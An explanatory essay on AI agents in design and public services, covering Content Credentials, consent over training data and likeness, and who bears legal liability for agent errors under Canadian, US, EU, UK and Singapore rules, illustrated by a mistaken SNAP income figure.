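A designer who wants to show which parts she made needs a record of the work. Content Credentials, a signed record that travels with a file, can provide one. They follow C2PA, an open standard that Adobe helped to create. When a program saves the file, it can list actions such as generating a picture or adjusting the colours, and name the software and the source files. It then calculates a hash, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file, and signs the record with a digital certificate. Anyone with a checking tool can later see the list and whether the file has changed.

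For the second version of the poster, the credentials could show that an AI model generated the trumpet player and that someone then edited the file in Photoshop. They would show less about who made each creative choice. An entry for a colour change might cover an hour of careful work or one sentence to the agent, unless the program records the two differently. Even a record that names the agent doesn't show how precise the volunteer's instructions were, and her copyright could depend on that.

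The record is also easy to lose, since screenshots don't include it and many social networks remove it from uploads. Adobe can keep a copy online and put an invisible watermark in the image that lets a checking tool find the copy. Without that backup, viewers lose the notice that AI made part of the picture, and the volunteer loses some evidence of her own work. She keeps the same copyright, which never depended on the credentials. A missing record doesn't prove that a person made the picture, since plenty of ordinary photographs have never had one. She would be wise to keep her sketches and the layered file, which are better evidence of her part in the poster.

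### Consent to the use of a designer's files

In June 2024, Adobe required users to accept updated terms to keep using its programs. The terms allowed Adobe to look at users' content, both automatically and manually, in some circumstances. Many designers feared that the company would train Firefly on their work or look at confidential projects for clients. Adobe replied that it had never trained Firefly on customers' files, and it rewrote the terms that month to rule this out. It does train Firefly on pictures that people submit to Adobe Stock, its image library.

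The designers' fears about training may have been mistaken, but their complaint about consent was fair, because someone with a brochure due at five o'clock will accept almost any terms in order to use Photoshop.

An agent has to read a file to edit it, and may send parts of the file to another company's model. Adobe has said that its partners are not allowed to train on customers' content. This rule doesn't help a designer whose contract with a client forbids her to show an unreleased product to anyone else. She would have to choose the model herself instead of leaving the choice to the agent, and keep always-on agents out of that client's folder.

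### Consent from people whose work or likeness the agent uses

The photographers and illustrators whose pictures were used to train the models have had less say. Adobe trained its Firefly models largely on Adobe Stock, under licences that many contributors had accepted before Firefly existed. It has paid them a bonus, but they couldn't opt out. Their consent was neither specific nor easy to revoke, although it was more than many other artists got. Evox, a car photography company, has sued Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt for allegedly using at least 100,000 of its photos without permission, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. A user who lets the agent choose among many companies' models has little way of knowing whose work trained the one it picks.

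Artists also object to imitations of their style. US copyright law doesn't generally protect style, so the volunteer could ask for a poster in a living illustrator's style without necessarily infringing copyright. She might still decide against it, particularly if the illustrator makes a living from posters.

If she uploads a photo of the band's trumpeter and asks the agent to put him on a beach, she also needs his permission to use his likeness, which Adobe can't give on his behalf. US protection against unauthorised use of a likeness varies by state. In 2024 the Copyright Office called for a federal law covering realistic digital copies of people, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office AI Report Says Creative Prompting Doesn’t Constitute Authorship* (2025). An agent could help by asking whether everyone in an uploaded photo has agreed. It couldn't check the answer, but the question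 would remind some users who had forgotten to get permission.

### Who pays if the poster infringes

An artist who recognises his own picture in a poster will probably take action against whoever published it. Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* reports that a freelance artist sued the publisher Hachette, alleging that it used AI to make book covers derived from his art. In July 2026 a judge dismissed the claims for now because the artist hadn't shown that the covers were similar enough to his work. An artist who suspects that a model learned from his pictures still has to identify a particular output that copies one of them.

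Adobe's standard terms leave most of this risk with the user. She is responsible for the content she makes and agrees to cover Adobe's losses if someone sues the company over it. The volunteer could therefore face a claim about a picture she had never seen. Large customers can get better terms. Adobe offers some businesses an indemnity, a promise to cover certain costs if someone claims that an eligible Firefly output infringes copyright. The indemnity generally doesn't cover output from other companies' models.

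When a business lets the agent choose the model, that choice may also determine whether Adobe or the business pays for a claim. Adobe could show in Plan Mode which model the agent will use and whether the indemnity covers it, so the user learns this while she can still change the plan.

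## Who answers in law when an agent does harm

A company like Adobe can specify in its contracts which of its customers' legal costs it will cover. Many people harmed by an agent have no contract that helps them, so they depend on general law, most of which predates AI agents. The best-known ruling so far concerns a chatbot that only gave advice.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. According to the site's chatbot, the airline had reduced fares for bereaved travellers, and people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. The chatbot's answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back and applied for the reduction within a week, but Air Canada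 refused to pay. One of its employees later admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. According to the ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website.

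That alone didn't win the case. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customers a duty of care, that its statement was misleading, that it had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers accepted all of this. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The fares and taxes he lists actually give damages of C$670.88, so two slips in the addition seem to have cost Moffatt C$20.)

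The ruling is a limited guide to agents. The tribunal is not a court, as Business Law Today points out, and its decisions don't bind other judges. In an email to other lawyers, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem "rather superficially". Air Canada also defended itself badly, giving the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and no copy of the contract terms the airline relied on. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools, which seems about right.

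Air Canada's chatbot misled one of the airline's own customers, so the ruling is most useful against organisations that deploy their own agents, such as a ministry or a university. A user who sends her own agent to a shop or a benefits office is closer to the airline's position than to the customer's, because other people may rely on what her agent tells them.

Warnings could change the result too. GOV.UK Chat's help page advises people to double-check its answers, and someone who ignores that advice may find it harder to show that they reasonably relied on an answer. The Air Canada ruling doesn't mention any such warning.

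### US rules on electronic agents

US law has addressed contracts made by software for more than twenty years. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999, is law in every state except New York, which has its own statute. Congress passed a similar federal law, the E-SIGN Act, in 2000. The U.S. Code defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or respond to electronic records, without a person reviewing it at the time. This definition covers AI agents as well as simpler programs, such as one that reorders warehouse stock.

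Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions, as the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* puts it. The official comments on the model law treat the software as a tool of the person who employs it, much as the appeals court treated Comet in Amazon's case against Perplexity. In an example from Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a user asks for running shoes under $100 and the agent buys a pair from Britain for £250. The shop may well have a valid contract with the user.

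E-SIGN is more cautious. A court can't reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", according to the text on Justia. The Act doesn't define when an action is attributable.

The user might try to recover the cost of the shoes from the agent's developer. The law firm Proskauer expects courts to look first at the developer's terms of service, which usually disclaim responsibility and may also require the user to cover the developer's losses. If the terms don't apply, UETA's default is that the user bears the result. Proskauer sees a weakness in this default, because UETA's comments trace the intention behind an automated contract to the "programming and use" of the machine, as if one person did both. But a developer could program a shopping agent to favour a partner's shop without the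 user intending it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* says that courts might refuse to enforce terms that put all the responsibility on users.

UETA also has a rule for correcting errors, but it is narrower than it appears. Under West Virginia's version, the Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, an individual who makes a mistake in an automated transaction can escape its effect only if she was dealing with someone else's electronic agent and it gave her no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. She must also report the mistake promptly, return what she received and not have benefited from it. The rule would protect a customer who types "11" instead of "1" at an automated checkout that has no confirmation page.

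The Future of Privacy Forum reads the rule as also letting people escape mistaken purchases by their own agents. UETA's official comments don't support that reading, because they limit the rule to mistakes that a person makes. If the customer's own agent orders eleven bags of dog food, the ordinary law of mistake applies. She would probably have to show that the shop had reason to know of the error, or that holding her to the order would be very unfair. The size of the order might not give the shop reason to know, because many kennels order that much.

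A confirmation step can make her legal position worse. Once the shop's software shows her the order and asks her to confirm it, she has had a chance to correct it, so the special rule no longer applies and she can lose her right to undo a mistake. Yet the permission experiments showed that such confirmations often do little to prevent mistakes.

These laws apply less clearly to government forms. E-SIGN covers business, consumer and commercial affairs and doesn't mention dealings with government. UETA does include them, and its comments treat a record that a person's software creates as that person's own act. A benefit application that an agent submits therefore probably counts as the applicant's own. Whether a false figure in it costs her money depends on the rules of the benefit.

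### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has banned the kind of defence that Rivers rejected. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused it autonomously. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

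AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the agent decided by itself, which would excuse a company however careless it had been. Baker Botts calls the ban narrow. It doesn't make anyone liable by itself, so the claimant still has to prove her case, and the defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was at fault. A company may try to bring the barred argument back as one about foreseeability, but the claimant can then at least ask how the company tested the agent and what complaints it had received.

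The law also applies to people who only use AI. If a landlord's AI agent sends a tenant a false eviction notice, neither the landlord nor the agent's developer can defend themselves by blaming the software.

### Product liability in Europe

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes it easier to claim against the companies that make software. The manufacturer must pay for damage that a defect in its software causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. A company that puts its own name on another firm's agent also counts as the manufacturer. The maker of a defective component, which could include the developer of the underlying model, can be liable alongside the manufacturer. Terms of service can't take away the injured person's right to compensation.

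The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which the EU corrected in May. Older law still governs agents already on sale by then, although a substantial update may bring them under the new rules.

The 27 member states have until 9 December to put the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in August that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no visible progress. A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so people in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on its old rules for a while.

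A bigger limit is that the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss. It covers death and injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of personal data such as family photos. If an agent deletes someone's photos, she may have a claim, but she probably doesn't if it fills in a form wrongly and she loses her housing benefit.

Free open-source software is exempt when its makers do not supply it as part of a business. The volunteers behind an open-source agent might therefore owe nothing. A company that sold a service built on that agent, as Einstein's maker did, would not be exempt.

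The rules on evidence are more helpful to claimants. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose what it knows. If the company does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when the technology makes one excessively hard to prove and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. The company may try to rebut either presumption. Covington (2025) expects the directive to lead to more claims. The European Commission also proposed a directive to help people who sue over careless use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

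### Europe's rules on data and high-risk AI

The GDPR may help someone with a financial loss more than product liability law does. It entitles people to compensation for financial loss and distress caused by a company or public body breaking data protection law. It also requires personal data to be accurate, so a company whose agent records the wrong income could have to defend its checks.

The GDPR's limits on automated decisions apply when a benefits agency's software alone refuses or cuts someone's payments, but usually not when a claimant's own agent picks a figure for a form. The UK relaxed its version of these limits in February 2026. Organisations there can now let software make more decisions alone, as long as they tell people about the decision and let them contest it and request human review.

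The EU AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. These include software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. In education, they include software that decides admissions, evaluates what students have learned or looks for cheating during tests. A European university's marking software and the software it uses to catch students' agents in an online exam could therefore both be high-risk.

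Developers of these systems must manage risks, test accuracy and design the software so that people can oversee it. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Public bodies must also assess the effects on people's rights before using one.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in fields such as education and access to essential services. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), lawmakers rejected a more flexible start date that depended on technical standards being ready. Systems already in use by the new date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so a ministry's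 existing benefits software could go without these protections for almost four more years.

A user's own agent will often stay outside the high-risk rules, because the benefits category covers systems that authorities use or that others use on their behalf. General-purpose agents may still fall under the rules without their providers intending it. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes draft guidance under which providers of agentic platforms should consistently rule out high-risk uses in their technical documents, marketing and contracts. A developer would fail this test if its terms forbade using the agent to mark essays but its adverts showed a teacher doing so.

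### Guidance from the UK and Singapore

Regulators from two other governments published their views on agents in January 2026. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes its report as early thinking, not guidance. But the law the report discusses is binding and divides duties according to who controls the data.

A council that offers residents an agent normally decides why and how the agent uses their data. This makes the council the "controller" under data protection law, with most of the duties. A developer that handles the data only on the council's instructions is a "processor", with fewer duties. If the developer uses residents' chats to train its next model, it becomes a controller for that use. A resident who uses an agent for her own household affairs normally has no duties under this law.

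The ICO warns that finding out why an agent acted as it did may require "an intensive investigation of logs". It was preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which would carry more weight than the report because courts must take such codes into account. In March the ICO and three other regulators published the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026). That paper isn't policy either, but the regulators agree that an agent's independence doesn't reduce the legal responsibility of the organisation using it. They also want clear thresholds for when an agent must ask a person for approval.

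Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, is voluntary. It recommends that organisations limit what an agent can reach, decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, and divide responsibilities by contract with the companies that supply the model and tools. It also gives end users some responsibility. Customers should know what an agent can do and whom to contact about problems, while staff who work with agents should have training. Giving employees some responsibility is reasonable, but members of the public can't take much responsibility for software they can't inspect.

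The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Is it binding? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada ruling | Only on Moffatt and the airline | Since February 2024 |
| UETA and E-SIGN | Yes, though New York has its own law in place of UETA | Now |
| AB 316 | Yes, in California | Since 1 January 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | Yes, through national laws | To products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 |
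| GDPR | Yes, in the EU | Since May 2018 |
| AI Act's high-risk duties for benefits and education | Yes, once they start | From 2 December 2027, or by 2 August 2030 for public authorities' older systems |
| ICO and DRCF papers | No | Not applicable |
| Singapore's framework | No | Not applicable |

### A false income figure on a benefit form

These rules can leave the cost of an ordinary mistake with the person least able to pay it. Imagine a mother in California who earns $900 every two weeks, or about $1,950 a month. She asks an agent in a benefits app to apply for SNAP food assistance. One company runs the app and another developed the model. The agent reads her payslip and enters $900 as her monthly income. She approves the form without noticing the error, and the county accepts the payslip as proof. Six months later, the county finds that it has overpaid her by $250 a month and demands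 $1,500 back.

She will probably have to repay the overpayment. SNAP's rules let the authorities recover the money even if the household made an innocent mistake or their own staff made the error. She can ask for a hearing, and the sum is worth checking first because such claims can be wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, wrongly claimed money from hundreds of thousands of people because it averaged their yearly income across fortnights. The county may also reduce the debt if she can't reasonably repay it within three years.

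An accusation of fraud would be much more serious, because a first offence usually means a year without benefits. The county would have to prove that she meant to deceive it. If she had told the agent "I get $900 every two weeks", that message would be good evidence that she didn't mean to. It would also help her defence if the agent had ticked the legal declaration for her, as both agents did in Propel's test. She would still owe the money even if she were cleared of fraud.

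Her best claim is probably against the company that runs the app. The payslip showed a two-week pay period, and a simple check would have caught the mistake. AB 316 stops the company from arguing in its defense that the agent acted by itself. But the company's terms may limit what it owes, and US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses.

She would also have trouble showing a loss. She was never entitled to the $1,500, so repaying it doesn't by itself leave her worse off than a correct form would have. She could claim for other losses the mistake caused, such as late fees on her rent after the county began cutting her payments. She would have a clearer case if the agent had entered too high an income, because she would have missed money she was entitled to, and SNAP generally restores missed benefits only when the agency was at fault.

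She would find it harder to claim against the model's developer, because she may have no contract with it and US product liability law, like the European directive, mainly covers injury and property damage. The app company may have a stronger claim if the developer promised that the model could read payslips reliably.

The county should have noticed the pay period too, but under SNAP its carelessness doesn't cancel her debt. Suing a public body for a careless check is also difficult. By contrast, the US Social Security Administration can waive repayment if the recipient wasn't at fault and recovering the money would be unfair or would leave them unable to pay for basic needs.

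What each party can prove depends on which records survive.

| Record | Who probably has it | What it could prove |
|---|---|---|
| Her messages to the agent | The app company | Whether she gave the right pay period |
| The agent's action log | The app company | What it read on the payslip and what it entered |
| The approval screen as she saw it | Perhaps nobody | Whether the figure was visible and labelled as monthly |
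| Test results and earlier complaints | The app company and the developer | Whether they knew about this kind of mistake |
| The case file | The county | Whether anyone compared the form with the payslip |

The app company holds most of the evidence that could be used against it. Rivers addressed a similar imbalance by assuming that Air Canada's missing evidence about fares wouldn't have helped the airline, and the European directive provides for a presumption of a defect. Neither approach helps much if the company deleted the logs before anyone noticed the problem. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would have been too short here, even if it had applied to this kind of app.

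The approval screen could easily decide the dispute. An action log might show that she tapped "Approve" after four seconds, which would make her look careless. A saved copy of the screen might show that the income figure was on the sixth page and that the app had never prompted her to open that page. The Future of Privacy Forum recommends action logs partly because they help companies show that a user authorised a purchase. Users should be able to get the same records for their own defence.

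### Whether anyone deserves the blame

Even with good records, there may be nobody who seems to deserve much blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they can control and foresee. The developers of a machine that learns don't write all the rules it follows, so they can't predict everything it will do. Its users have even less control. Blaming the machine makes no sense, since it can't feel guilt or pay compensation. So there will be some harms for which it would be unfair to blame anyone, and these should become more common as machines act more independently.

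The mother's case doesn't fit this argument very well. The agent confused two weeks' pay with a month's, which is an old mistake that people make too. Nobody could have predicted that it would misread her payslip that day, but the app company could have foreseen this type of error and added a check. Much of what looks like unpredictable behaviour by an agent is a familiar type of error that someone could have planned for.

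Matthias's argument works better when everyone has been careful. Suppose the developer had tested the model on thousands of payslips, the app had checked the pay period, the mother had read the form and a caseworker had reviewed it, but an unusual layout misled them all. It would be unfair to blame any of them, but somebody has to bear the $1,500.

The law can decide who pays for harm without blaming anyone. Employers pay for mistakes their staff make at work even when the employer did nothing wrong, and manufacturers have long paid for defects they couldn't reasonably have prevented. This is practical because a company can spread the cost over all its customers or insure against it, and having to pay gives it a reason to look for the next mistake. For the same reasons, the app company should pay before the mother does.

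A company can pay compensation without explaining what went wrong or correcting its agent, and people who have been harmed often want an explanation more than the money. A duty to pay should therefore come with a duty to investigate. The duty to pay could also discourage charities from offering free agents to people on benefits, since compensation for a few hundred wrong forms might bankrupt them. Shared insurance would reduce that risk, as would a rule that the state writes off small overpayments caused by innocent mistakes.

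UETA and SNAP also assign responsibility without requiring fault, but they assign it to the user, which doesn't help the mother. SNAP's rules for human helpers are a better model, because they can make a representative who causes an overpayment responsible for repaying it. If that rule also covered companies whose agents fill in the forms, the county could recover the $1,500 from the app company when the log shows that the mother gave the right figure.
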